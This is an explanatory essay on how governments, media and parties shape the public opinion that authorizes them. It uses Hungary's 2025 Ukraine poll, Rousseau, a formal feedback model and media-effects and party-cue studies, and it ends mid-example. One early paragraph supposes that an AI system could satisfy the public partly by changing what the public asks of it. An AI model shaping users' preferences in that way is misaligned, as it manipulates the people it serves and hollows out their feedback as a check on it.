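# Endogenous Preferences and the Circularity Problem in Democratic Legitimacy

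## When rulers help to form the opinion that authorizes them

Democratic governments claim a right to rule because the people chose them, and they defend policies by pointing to what the public wants. But governments, parties and mass media also work to influence what the public wants. A preference is *endogenous* when the institution or process that should respond to it helped produce it. The *circularity problem* is the worry that consent cannot authorize a power that produced it. The worry goes back at least to the eighteenth century, and some defenders of democracy have largely conceded the facts behind it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, for example, thought that the popular will in modern politics was mostly a "manufactured will".

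The question now arises for AI systems too. Developers use people's opinions to decide how these systems should behave, and people form some of those opinions while using the systems. A system could then satisfy the public partly by changing what the public asks of it.

### Hungary's vote on Ukraine

In March 2025 Viktor Orbán, then prime minister of Hungary, proposed a public vote on whether Ukraine should join the European Union. His government opposed Ukrainian membership and could already block it, because every step towards accession needs the agreement of all member states. The vote, named Voks 2025 ("Vote 2025") by the government, had one yes-or-no question and no legal force.

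The government campaigned heavily for the poll. Telex's *One-third of voters cast their votes in the government's advisory poll* (2025) reports that it advertised on billboards across the country and on public television during football matches, wrote to email addresses it held for vaccine information, and urged ministry staff and soldiers to take part. Fidesz, the governing party, warned that Ukrainian membership would bring infectious diseases and criminals, end the bonus pension payment, and draw Hungary into a war from which its soldiers would return in coffins. DW's *Orban to continue anti-Ukrainian course after 'referendum'* (2025) describes a ten-second video in which a former government spokeswoman, beside a man tied up in the boot of a car, warned of organ dealers and human traffickers.

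Orbán announced the result in Brussels in June, just before a summit of EU leaders. *Ninety-five per cent of voters of Vote2025 rejected Ukraine's EU accession*, on the prime minister's website miniszterelnok.hu, reports 2,284,732 votes, 2,168,431 of them against accession. Orbán claimed a robust mandate and said he would speak for more than two million Hungarians. The next day he told public radio that those votes had prevented Ukraine's accession, according to Daily News Hungary's *PM Orbán acknowleged the heroic fight of Ukraine*.

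The 95% result is hard to trust for several reasons. Only about 29% of registered voters took part, according to Telex, and they were self-selected. The government could not say whether it would detect people who voted both on paper and online, and DW noted that it allowed no independent count. The largest opposition party, Tisza, ran a survey at about the same time and received 1.1 million responses, with 58.2% in favour of Ukrainian membership. Márk Stégmayer, who gives that figure in Social Europe's *Hungary's 'National Consultations' Are Not Referendums*, adds that earlier government questionnaires usually opened with a letter from the prime minister that hinted at the desired answers.

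It is harder to establish whether the campaign changed many minds. Telex's *EU poll shows impact of Hungarian government's campaign against Ukraine's EU accession* (2025) reported 34% support and 60% opposition among Hungarians. Support had fallen by five points in half a year and opposition had risen by six, which Telex attributed to the campaign. The figures come from Eurobarometer (2025), the EU's regular opinion survey, which asked about candidate status, a stage before membership. According to the European Commission (2025), the interviews took place between 26 March and 22 April, ending two months before voting closed, so the results could reflect only the campaign's opening. Support was also falling across the EU, from around 65% in 2022 to just over 50%, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation.

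Hungarians were divided when asked a different question. Republikon Institute's *Opinions on Ukraine's EU membership* (2025) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 adults from the spring of 2025, in which 46% rejected membership altogether, 32% accepted it on the same timetable as other candidates, and another 15% accepted a faster one. The campaign may have moved some people, but the 95% was probably due mostly to who chose to answer. A government can appear to have consent in this way without persuading anybody. That is a simpler abuse than the one at issue here, in which people do come to hold the opinion that their rulers then cite.

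### The terms

A *preference* ranks options. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Claudia Landwehr points out in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation* that preferences both explain what people do and provide a measure of how well they fare. She contrasts rational choice theory, which models people as choosing the best means to given ends and treats preferences as exogenous (fixed before a decision process starts), with theories of deliberative democracy, which expect discussion to change preferences.

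Landwehr argues that most preferences derive from more general ones by way of beliefs. Her example is a person who wants a long life, therefore a healthy diet, therefore vitamins, therefore fresh vegetables. If this person learns that frozen vegetables contain more vitamins, the preference about vegetables changes but the wish for a long life does not. An *opinion* here means a person's judgement on a public question, which usually combines such wishes with beliefs about what a policy would do. A Hungarian could oppose Ukrainian membership because he wants peace and believes that membership means war. A campaign can shape his opinion by shaping that belief, without changing his wish for peace.

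*Authorization* is the act by which people give someone the right to decide on their behalf, usually through an election. *Legitimacy* is the right to rule that authorization should confer. Social scientists also use "legitimacy" to mean citizens' belief that their rulers have this right. The distinction matters here because a ruler who is good at shaping opinion can strengthen the belief, but it is disputed whether he thereby gains the right.

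*Responsiveness* is the degree to which policy changes because public opinion changes. *Congruence* is the match between policy and opinion at one time, whichever caused the other. Before the summit, a government spokesman claimed responsiveness by saying that the result of Voks 2025 would determine Hungary's position. Telex observed that the government had already made its position clear. Congruence was close to perfect on the official figures, but nobody offered the evidence needed to show responsiveness, which is that a "yes" would have changed the policy.

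### Rousseau's circle and a small model

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), held that only the general will, the will of a people aimed at its common good, may direct a state. In the seventh chapter of Book II, he asks how a people could first come to have good laws. People would need public spirit to recognize good laws and vote for them, but they get public spirit from living under good laws. For a new people to manage this, he writes, "the effect would have to become the cause".

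Rousseau's solution is a lawgiver, an exceptional person who drafts the laws and wins people over by appealing to the gods, because argument will not yet persuade them. This seems to recreate the problem, so Rousseau gives the lawgiver no office and no right to enact his draft, on which the people must still vote freely. The lawgiver therefore gains no power from the opinion he forms. Modern governments lack this separation, since they campaign for their policies while in office and then stand for re-election on them.

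What happens when influence runs both ways, all the time, is easier to see with numbers. The following model is an illustration made for this purpose, with values chosen for easy arithmetic and fitted to no data. Put policy on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *b* be what the public would want without the rulers' influence and *e* what the rulers want. Opinion is *o* and policy is *p*:

o = (1 − s)b + s·p

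p = r·o + (1 − r)e

The strength of the rulers' influence is *s*: at 0 the public ignores existing policy, and at 1 it simply comes to favour whatever policy is in force. Responsiveness is *r*: at 1 the rulers do what the public asks, and at 0 they please themselves. Putting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms in *o* gives

o = [(1 − s)b + s(1 − r)e] / (1 − sr)

The table uses b = 0 and e = 1, so that rulers and public start at opposite ends, and r = 0.8, so that the rulers are fairly responsive. The last column gives the share of *b* in the final policy, which is r(1 − s)/(1 − sr).

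| Influence (s) | Opinion (o) | Policy (p) | Gap between them | Share of b in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The result in the bottom row comes about gradually. Opinion starts at 0, and the rulers, who concede most but not all of what the public wants, set policy at 0.20. The public gets used to this and moves to 0.18. The rulers respond to the new opinion, again adding a little of their own preference, and policy goes to 0.34. Opinion follows to 0.31, policy to 0.45, and so on until opinion settles at 0.64 and policy at 0.71.

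Congruence improves down the table while policy moves away from what the public would have wanted without the rulers' influence. This does not depend on the particular numbers. The gap between policy and opinion equals (1 − r)(1 − s)(e − b)/(1 − sr), which shrinks as *s* grows whenever *r* is below 1 and the two sides disagree. A researcher who measured responsiveness would not notice anything wrong, because in every row policy moves by 0.8 for each unit that opinion moves. In a country where rulers had no influence on opinion and responsiveness was 0.93, the gap would be 0.07, the same as in the bottom row, but policy would stand at 0.07 instead of 0.71.

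When s = r = 1, both equations reduce to o = p, so they hold for any shared value of o and p. The rulers then do what the public wants, but the public also wants whatever the rulers do, so their agreement doesn't settle what the policy should be.

The model assumes that rulers influence opinion only through the policy in force, so fully responsive rulers (r = 1) end up exactly at *b* as long as *s* is below 1. Orbán's government, however, argued for its aim directly. If *e* replaces *p* in the first equation to represent this, influence of 0.9 takes opinion to 0.90 and policy to 0.92, and perfect responsiveness only lowers policy to 0.90. The model also leaves out opponents who pull opinion the other way. It shows that a close match between policy and opinion is weak evidence of popular rule unless one knows something about *s*, but it cannot establish how large *s* is in any real case.

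### If all preferences are shaped

Everyone's preferences are shaped by influences such as parents, schools, advertisers, friends and the news. If any influence disqualified an opinion, no opinion would count, and no government could claim authority from one. The model avoids this problem because *b*, the opinion people would hold without their *rulers'* influence, still reflects the influence of others. But *b* may be hard to determine. Republikon Institute says that Hungarians had no strong opinion on Ukrainian membership before 2022, so there is no earlier view to go back to.

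The circle is troubling because rulers draw their authority from the opinion they influenced. A judge does not dismiss a juror for holding beliefs she picked up from others over her lifetime, but does dismiss her on learning that the defendant has been coaching her about the case. Her verdict might be correct, but the court can no longer use it as a test of the defendant. It is true that all jurors have been influenced by others, but that would not persuade anyone to keep her.

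A second reason comes from Landwehr, who points out that if a process changed all of people's preferences, no standard from outside the process would remain for judging its results. She also thinks that manipulation does more harm when the preferences it changes are more abstract, because people are then less likely to find out that someone misled them. If a man opposes Ukrainian membership because he expects it to bring war, events could prove him wrong, unless the government blocks membership. But no event would correct him if a campaign had taught him to value hostility towards Ukrainians for its own sake.

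Not all influence by rulers is suspect. People who come to like a public health service after using it have learned something, even though the government provided the experience. In the model, both such learning and the car-boot video count as *s*, which is the model's main weakness as a guide to what is wrong with influence.

### Three versions of the objection

People who complain that rulers shaped the opinion that authorizes them may be objecting to any of three different things, and an arrangement that resolves one objection may not resolve the others.

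**Tainted origin** is a complaint about how people came to hold their opinion. An opinion that rests on lies, fear or missing information lends little authority to what follows from it, whoever is to blame. Even a false rumour that nobody planned can taint an opinion. The complaint fairly applies to the warnings about organ dealers. But it is hard to say what a sound origin would be, since a standard that excluded all outside influence would exclude every opinion.

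**Control by an interested agent** concerns who holds power over opinion. In its strong form, *dominating control*, one agent or group can not only influence the popular will but give it any content they choose. This can be objectionable even when every statement is true. A government that owned all the newspapers and printed only accurate reports would still decide which accurate reports people read. Orbán's government had public television and state mailing lists, which Tisza did not, but it fell well short of dominating control. Hungarians turned the government's videos into hundreds of mocking memes, DW reported, and 79% of Tisza's voters in the Republikon Institute poll accepted Ukrainian membership on one timetable or the other.

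**Loss of an independent check** occurs when public opinion follows the rulers whatever they do. Public approval is valuable partly because the public might refuse it. Without that possibility, approval doesn't show whether the rulers govern well, and it doesn't restrain them. The loss can happen without lies or a plan, for instance if busy people trust whoever is in office. The last column of the table is a rough measure of it.

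Hungarian voters kept this check over who held office. Orbán conceded defeat in the April 2026 election, which had a record turnout, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is less clear whether voters kept the check over policy. In the weeks after the vote, 54% of Hungarians still opposed lifting the block on Ukraine's accession talks, according to a survey for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, summarized in Telex's *ECFR* (2026). Nobody can say how much of that opposition the old government's campaign produced. The new government later withdrew its objection to opening the last groups of negotiating chapters, but only after a delay that it did not explicitly explain. In Kyiv Independent's *Hungary lifts block on further progress for Ukraine, Moldova EU membership bids*, EU diplomats suggest that it had not wanted to look soft on Kyiv after years of its predecessor's messaging.

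## How news coverage changes what the public thinks important

The model in the first section represents rulers' entire influence on opinion with a single number, *s*. In practice this influence has several parts, and researchers have spent more than fifty years measuring one of them, the effect of news coverage. Even where the press is free, governments supply much of the material for the news, and most people have few other ways to follow national politics.

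Researchers distinguish three effects of news coverage, none of which requires a false report. Suppose newspapers report on hospital waiting lists every day for a month. If readers come to see health care as one of the country's main problems, that is *agenda-setting*, the effect of coverage on which issues people think important. If they then judge the prime minister more by her record on hospitals, that is *priming*, the effect of coverage on which issues people use to judge leaders. If the reports blame the waiting on a shortage of money, and readers come to favour higher spending, that is *framing*, the effect of how an issue is described on people's opinion of it.

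American social scientists of the 1940s expected to find that propaganda easily changed people's minds, but found that it mostly reinforced what people already thought. Researchers then turned to a remark by the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press is often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

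### Agenda-setting

McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested Cohen's idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Interviewers asked 100 registered voters, none of whom had firmly decided how to vote, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Coders sorted the answers into 15 categories, along with political stories from the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. They also separated major stories from minor ones by length and position. A television story counted as major if it ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories.

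The correlation between the emphasis that major news items placed on each issue and the emphasis that voters placed on it was +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match. For minor items it was +0.979. These figures are very high, perhaps partly because the paper's tables list only five main issues. They also compare voters as a group with the news as a whole, so they do not show whether the people who saw the most coverage of law and order were the ones who worried about it.

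McCombs and Shaw also checked whether people noticed only the news about their own side. For the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, 18 of 24 comparisons showed that their concerns matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred candidate or party. That counts against selective attention, but one would expect the same result if voters and journalists were reacting to the same events.

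A correlation between news coverage and voters' concerns does not show what caused it. Coverage may have made voters worry about law and order, editors may have covered it because their readers were worried, or riots and the Vietnam War may have driven both. McCombs and Shaw accepted that their figures did not prove agenda-setting, but they thought it the most plausible explanation. Few voters could observe national politics except through the news, and other research had found that journalists and audiences differ sharply over what is newsworthy. Five of the nine outlets were national and the other four came from outside Chapel Hill, so the town's voters could hardly have set the outlets' priorities.

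That last argument is weaker than it looks. Chapel Hill's voters may have shared the worries of voters everywhere, and national editors could have responded to those worries. A family with a son of draft age had reason to care about Vietnam regardless of television coverage. In a later overview, McCombs reports correlations of +0.50 or better in the vast majority of comparisons, but more correlations of the same kind don't show whether coverage shapes public concern or follows it.

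An experiment can settle whether news coverage changes what viewers think important, because the researcher decides who sees what. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch the previous evening's network news on four successive days. The viewers believed they were helping to evaluate news programmes and did not know that the researchers had removed some stories and inserted real ones from a television archive. Over the four days of the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, while 15 others saw none.

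The people who saw the defence stories ranked defence sixth among eight national problems beforehand and second a day after the last broadcast. Its rank was stable in the other group. The change looks smaller on the underlying scale of 4 to 20, where the two groups ended about 1.7 points apart after adjustment for their earlier answers. In a second experiment, with 44 people, defence rose from sixth to fourth and pollution from fifth to second. Stories about inflation had no such effect, probably because viewers had rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 before they saw any.

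Iyengar and colleagues found that viewers who remembered more of the stories did not become more concerned, which suggests that coverage does not work mainly by teaching people that a problem is serious. It mattered more whether viewers argued with the stories. The more objections they listed, the less their concern grew (a correlation of −0.40), and people who knew more about politics listed more objections. One viewer called a report on toxic waste overdone because the reporter had admitted to having no evidence of a link with lung disease. Viewers who don't argue may take prominence as a sign of importance more or less automatically.

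King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a randomized experiment with real news outlets after nearly five years of negotiation and preparation. In each trial, two to five mostly small outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for the articles to appear in, so public interest could not have determined the timing. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about each policy area nationwide.

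Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to roughly zero by the sixth. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume or about 10% of a week's. This is a large effect for about three additional articles. Democrats and Republicans responded to about the same degree, as did men and women. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the side the articles took, though this may only mean that different people chose to post.

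People may post about a subject without thinking it important, so the experiment measures agenda-setting only indirectly. The researchers also avoided breaking news and tended to choose quiet weeks, when a few articles may attract attention more easily. Still, a handful of editors changed what people said in public, and politicians pay attention to that.

### Priming

A change in what people have in mind can change whom they support. Suppose that a voter judges a president on two issues. She gives him 80 out of 100 for his handling of a foreign crisis and 30 for the economy. Her approval is an average of the two, in which *w* is the weight she puts on the crisis:

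approval = w × 80 + (1 − w) × 30

If she thinks mostly about the economy, so that *w* is 0.3, her approval is 45. If the crisis then fills the news for a month and raises *w* to 0.7, her approval rises to 65, although her views on the crisis and the economy haven't changed. If she votes for any president she rates above 50, he has gained her vote.

The gain equals the change in weight times the difference between the two ratings, here 0.4 × 50 = 20. A president whose ratings vary widely across issues can therefore gain a lot by getting one of their stronger issues into the news, but would gain nothing if the ratings were all the same.

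Iyengar and colleagues looked for such changes in weight by asking their viewers to rate Jimmy Carter, who had just lost the presidency. In the second experiment, the correlation between ratings of Carter's record on defence and ratings of his overall performance was 0.88 among viewers of the defence stories and 0.53 among the other viewers. For inflation the figures were 0.63 and 0.39. The inflation stories had apparently changed the standard by which people judged Carter, even though they had not made inflation seem more important. The results for Carter's competence were less consistent, and in the first experiment they were strongly in the opposite direction.

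A scandal provided a test outside the laboratory. In November 1986 Americans learned that officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted the money to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. *Altering the Foundations of Support for the President Through Priming* (Krosnick and Kinder, 1990) used a national election survey from that year to compare opinion before and after the disclosure. Afterwards, people's views on intervention in Central America counted for more in how they judged Reagan's performance. The shift was greater among people who knew little about politics, which fits the New Haven finding that better-informed viewers argue back. But a scandal brings new information about a president as well as more coverage of an issue, and this comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

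Both studies infer priming from a closer link between people's views on an issue and their views of the president. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, points out that the link could also grow closer because people adopt the positions of a president they already support. A Reagan supporter who has never thought about Nicaragua might learn from the news that Reagan supports the Contras and decide to support them too. Her two views would then agree, even though she gives Nicaragua no more weight than before in judging Reagan. Lenz re-examined four supposed cases of priming using surveys that followed the same people over time, and found little evidence of priming in any of them.

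Both may happen, to different people or on different issues. *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) argues that coverage tends to prime settled attitudes and change unsettled ones. If so, the Hungarian campaign was more likely to create opinions about Ukraine's EU membership than to prime them, since Republikon Institute thought that Hungarians had no strong view on it before 2022.

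The two explanations pose different problems for consent. If Lenz is right, a leader helps to form the opinion that he then appears to represent, which is the circularity problem in its simplest form. If priming is the explanation, people's policy preferences stay the same and only their judgment of the leader changes, so a researcher looking for manipulated preferences would find none.

### Framing

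Framing has a similar effect within a single issue, making some aspects more prominent than others. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how agenda-setting research moved from studying which issues are prominent to studying which aspects of an issue are.

Whether the Ku Klux Klan should be free to hold a rally, for example, involves both free speech and public order, and many people value both. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local television reports about a Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech report were more willing to tolerate the Klan. The reports apparently worked by changing how much importance people gave to public order, much as the coverage in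 the priming example changed how much importance people gave to issues.

Each of these viewers heard only one side, however, which is unusual in a country with an organized opposition. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) varied how many sides people heard on two issues, a plan to manage urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. A strong frame, one that people find persuasive, moved opinion when it stood alone, but strong frames from opposite sides tended to offset each other. Repeating a weak frame did little to increase its effect, and a strong frame usually outweighed a weak one. Competition therefore helps most when both sides have a persuasive case and people hear both. Even then, the better-founded case may not win, because a misleading frame can be persuasive too.

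The order in which people hear the frames can also matter. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) found that participants held on to the opinion they formed from the first frame about as firmly as if they had heard that frame several times, possibly because they searched for information in a biased way. A government that raises an issue often gets to describe it first, as Orbán's did when it called a vote on Ukraine, and replies may then come too late to offset its frame.

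Learning new facts may change people's opinions less than one would expect. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with about 15,000 readers of Focus Online, a large German news portal. Participants saw a copy of its homepage with one short item that was either true or false. Of those shown a true item reporting that crime had fallen for a fifth year, 68.5% answered correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those shown a false item reporting a rise. Yet the two groups hardly differed in how safe they felt walking alone after dark or in their support for facial recognition in public places. The pattern was the same for items on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap.

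Participants glanced at a homepage only once and answered questions immediately afterward, so slower effects remain possible. A preference for facial recognition also depends on much besides the crime rate. But the first section described preferences as resting on chains of beliefs, and here a false report changed one belief without visibly changing anything further along the chain.

### Who sets the media's agenda

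If coverage influences the public, whoever influences coverage has some power over opinion. McCombs and Shaw found that their nine outlets largely agreed about the major stories of the campaign. They attributed this to shared professional norms and to the wire services, which supply the same reports to many outlets. Editors still had plenty of choice, since a newspaper used only about 15% of the material available on a given day. Candidates also influenced the coverage, which reflected to a considerable degree what they chose to talk about or could not avoid. Hubert Humphrey, the sitting vice-president, had to spend much of his time on Vietnam, while his opponent Richard Nixon did not.

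Iyengar and colleagues thought political motives mattered less than routines, internal power struggles and commercial pressure, which decided most of what the networks showed. King and colleagues worried more about the views of media owners, because a few small outlets could have so much influence. A government can also use journalists' habits to get coverage without owning any outlets. A national vote or a summit is news by any professional standard, so even hostile outlets have to report it.

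A sponsor can also buy space on a news site. Anand and colleagues placed some of their items in the homepage's advertising column, as content paid for by an invented, unknown site. The true and false items on crime produced a difference of 23.7 percentage points in correct answers there, compared with 33.3 points in the news column. An unknown sponsor can apparently get about 70% of a major newsroom's effect on what readers believe to be true.

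Social media companies now make many of the choices editors used to make, using software that decides which posts each user sees first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to this ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions, including in which policy issues they gave priority. Switching it off had no comparable effect, perhaps because users kept following the accounts they had found through it. The change in priorities is agenda-setting in the strict sense, but the feed did more than direct attention, since it also changed views on the war in Ukraine.

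Search engines probably have less power over the agenda, because users arrive with a topic in mind. They may have more power over framing, since the order of the results affects which description users see first.

### Influence without lies

These effects give only limited support to the objection from *tainted origin*. The stories that Iyengar and colleagues inserted were genuine broadcasts, and someone who worried more about defence after seeing them need not have believed anything false. Her priorities depended on what happened to be on television, but everyone's priorities depend on something of the kind, because nobody can attend to every problem. The false report about crime is a clear case of taint, but it changed people's beliefs and barely changed their policy preferences.

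*Control by an interested agent* is a more serious worry, because whoever selects the news can use these effects on purpose. But the experiments come nowhere near showing dominating control. Researchers chose the relevant coverage that people saw in the laboratory, and even then the effects were weaker when people knew the subject well, already cared about the problem, or saw an opposing frame. A ruler would get the full benefit only with nearly as much control over coverage as the researchers had.

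Priming most strongly supports the third objection, the *loss of an independent check*. If a government can influence which issues voters have in mind, it can improve its rating without improving its record or persuading anyone that the record is better. Priming can also hurt rulers who do not control the news. After the press reported the arms sales that Reagan's officials had tried to keep secret, many Americans judged him more by what he was doing in Central America.

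## How voters take positions from parties, and when they resist

News coverage mostly affects which issues people think about. Parties can affect opinion more directly, because a voter who learns where her party stands may take the same position. A *party cue* is information about where a party or leader stands that citizens use to form their own views. Lenz's Reagan supporter, who came to back the Contras because Reagan did, was following one. If most voters did this most of the time, a party that cited its supporters' opinions would mainly be citing positions they had taken from it.

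### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divided the formation of opinion into steps. People first have to *receive* a political message, which means coming across it and understanding it. Then they have to *accept* it. When an interviewer later asks for their view, they *sample* the ideas they have accepted, relying on whichever come to mind most easily. In this receive-accept-sample model, the chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the product of the first two steps:

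chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting

People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also notice more often that a message conflicts with their values or comes from the other side. The two chances therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose a government campaigns for a pension cut among people inclined to oppose it (the numbers are invented):

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
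|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The middle group moves most, because its members hear enough to be affected and know too little to resist. This result depends on how strongly the most attentive people resist. If they had a 0.4 chance of accepting the message once they heard it, they would move most instead, with a 0.36 chance overall.

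Resistance also depends on what other leaders do. When all the main parties support a policy, no party gives its voters a reason to reject it. If everyone who receives the message then has a 0.8 chance of accepting it, the chances of changing position are 0.16, 0.40 and 0.72 for citizens with low, medium and high attention to politics. The most attentive citizens, whom one would expect to scrutinize their leaders, are the most likely to adopt their leaders' position.

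*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) models how voters respond when leaders disagree and send opposing messages. For example, an attentive Democrat might have a 90% chance of receiving each party's message and, once she receives it, an 80% chance of accepting her own party's and a 10% chance of accepting the other's. She is then eight times as likely to take up the Democratic message as the Republican one (72% against 9%). An inattentive Democrat might have a 20% chance of receiving each message, and then an 80% chance of accepting her own party's and a 60% chance of accepting the other's, so she is only slightly more likely to take up the Democratic message (16% against 12%). Attentive partisans therefore end up much further apart than inattentive ones.

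Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reports that in 2008 American Democrats and Republicans differed most among the best informed, on issues from Iraq to handguns. In the best-informed quarter of registered voters, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27% of the others in that quarter. A view on taxes does not imply a view on abortion, so Zaller suspects that many people took both views from their party. He accepts that the figures don't prove this, since well-informed people with similar values might reach similar conclusions independently.

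### Who follows whom

A party and its supporters can agree because the supporters adopted the party's positions, because the party adopted theirs, or because people chose a party they already agreed with. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, can help show whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. Suppose a candidate comes out in favour of a policy between two interviews. If people vote on policy, those who opposed it in the first interview should turn against the candidate by the second. If they follow leaders, the candidate's earlier supporters should come round to the policy. Lenz used panel surveys in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) and found mainly the second pattern. Voters did respond to how well politicians had performed in office,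 but rarely to their policies.

Zaller regards this as perhaps the best evidence that presidents can lead their supporters' opinions. He also sees a problem in it for his own book, because when partisans voted, they gave little weight to the opinions they had picked up. For the circularity problem, this means that a president who cites polls of his supporters as a mandate for a policy may be hearing his own view repeated, but he probably didn't win office because of that view.

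Panel surveys don't show why voters adopt a candidate's positions. A supporter who adopts a candidate's position after a presidential debate may have found the argument convincing, or may have deferred to the candidate without weighing any argument. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler 2017) sets out what three accounts predict when politicians tell voters that they support a policy the voters oppose.

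| Account | Does the politician lose support? | Does the voter's opinion change? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters judge politicians on issues | Yes | No |
| Politicians persuade with arguments | Yes, unless the argument is persuasive | Only if the argument is persuasive |
| Voters adopt politicians' positions | No | Yes |

To test these, Broockman and Butler worked with eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest, who sent constituents letters on official notepaper. A survey had already identified issues on which each constituent disagreed with the legislator or had no opinion. In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to a randomly chosen half of 1,146 voters about such issues. About a week later, those who got a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him than the rest.

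The second experiment, with the other seven legislators, varied how fully the letters justified the legislator's position. Some constituents received a brief letter that stated the position and only asserted that it would do good. Others received several sentences of reasons, for example that a state pension plan for private workers could copy a successful one for public employees. A third group received a letter that stated no position. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the brief letters moved opinion by about 0.04 and the fuller ones by about 0.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Constituents who had disagreed with the legislator's position didn't think less of the legislator afterwards.

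These results fit the third account best, although some people may have skipped the longer arguments. The effects are small, and nobody sent the same voters a letter from the other side. Follow-up interviews reached only 33% of the original respondents in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

### When a party changes its mind

A letter is a weaker cue than a governing party's change of position. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, hoping that the aftermath of the financial crisis would push parties into sudden changes. Several major parties, including the prime minister's, did reverse their positions on two welfare programmes, proposing to halve a widely used unemployment insurance scheme and later to abolish a popular early retirement scheme.

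Both times, supporters of these parties moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar people whose party had not moved. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them. In one case, the interviews before and after the change were less than two months apart, which left little time for anything else to shift opinion. But the parties also defended their proposals in public, so we cannot tell from the panel how much of the shift came from their arguments.

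Finnish voters reacted similarly in 2020, when a centre-left government decided to phase out extended unemployment benefits for older workers. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025) found that the governing parties' voters became considerably more supportive of the cut, whatever their ideology or economic interest. They conclude that such flexibility reduces the grounds for holding parties accountable. But they analysed only people who preferred the same party in both interviews, which excluded anyone who left a governing party in protest. The analysis therefore probably understates how far voters held the government to account.

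A Norwegian case shows why studies of party influence need to compare a party's voters with those of other parties. In February 2015 the Centre Party withdrew its support for a national ban on street begging, after two weeks of public criticism that the bill would punish people who gave beggars food or shelter. Nordø (2020), in *Do Voters Follow?*, found that the party's voters then turned against a ban, as the theory of party cues predicts, but that voters of all the other parties did so to the same degree. The public debate had apparently moved everyone, and the Centre Party may have been following opinion too.

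Zaller now thinks he underestimated this kind of influence on parties. In 1963, John F. Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls didn't show that voters felt that strongly, but he acted as if they did. Parties choose positions partly by guessing what the public will accept, so the cues they give voters are endogenous too.

### Voters with something to lose

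People have most reason to reject a party's cue when the policy would cost them money. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *Party over Pocketbook?*, studied such a case during a Danish pay dispute in spring 2018, when the organization of local governments threatened to lock out 250,000 public employees. Its chairman, a member of the centre-right Liberals, announced the lockout one day before a Social Democrat took over the post as scheduled. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the employers' position to either party, and they randomly varied which one their survey of public employees mentioned.

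Social Democratic employees scored 0.84 on a scale of support for the unions' demands when the survey named the Liberals and 0.72 when it named their own party, a difference of 13 points before rounding. Among Liberal employees, the difference was 5 points. The 13-point difference is substantial for an issue that three-quarters of public employees were following closely. In an earlier experiment on 48 issues, which Slothuus and Bisgaard use as a benchmark, party cues moved agreement by about 8 points on average, and by about 3 where people already knew the parties' positions.

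When the survey named the Liberals, 32% of Social Democratic employees gave the unions consistently strong support, compared with 9% when it named their own party. But very few moved to the employers' side. The cue made people less insistent on their demands without reversing them, which is well short of the dominating control described in the second version of the objection.

### When following is a reasonable inference

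Following a party can look mindless, but a voter may have good reasons for it. On the *signalling* account, a party's endorsement is evidence about something she cannot easily check for herself. Suppose she thinks a pension reform is as likely to help people like her as to harm them. She believes that her party would endorse a helpful reform 80% of the time and a harmful one 30% of the time. After the party endorses it, the probability that it helps is

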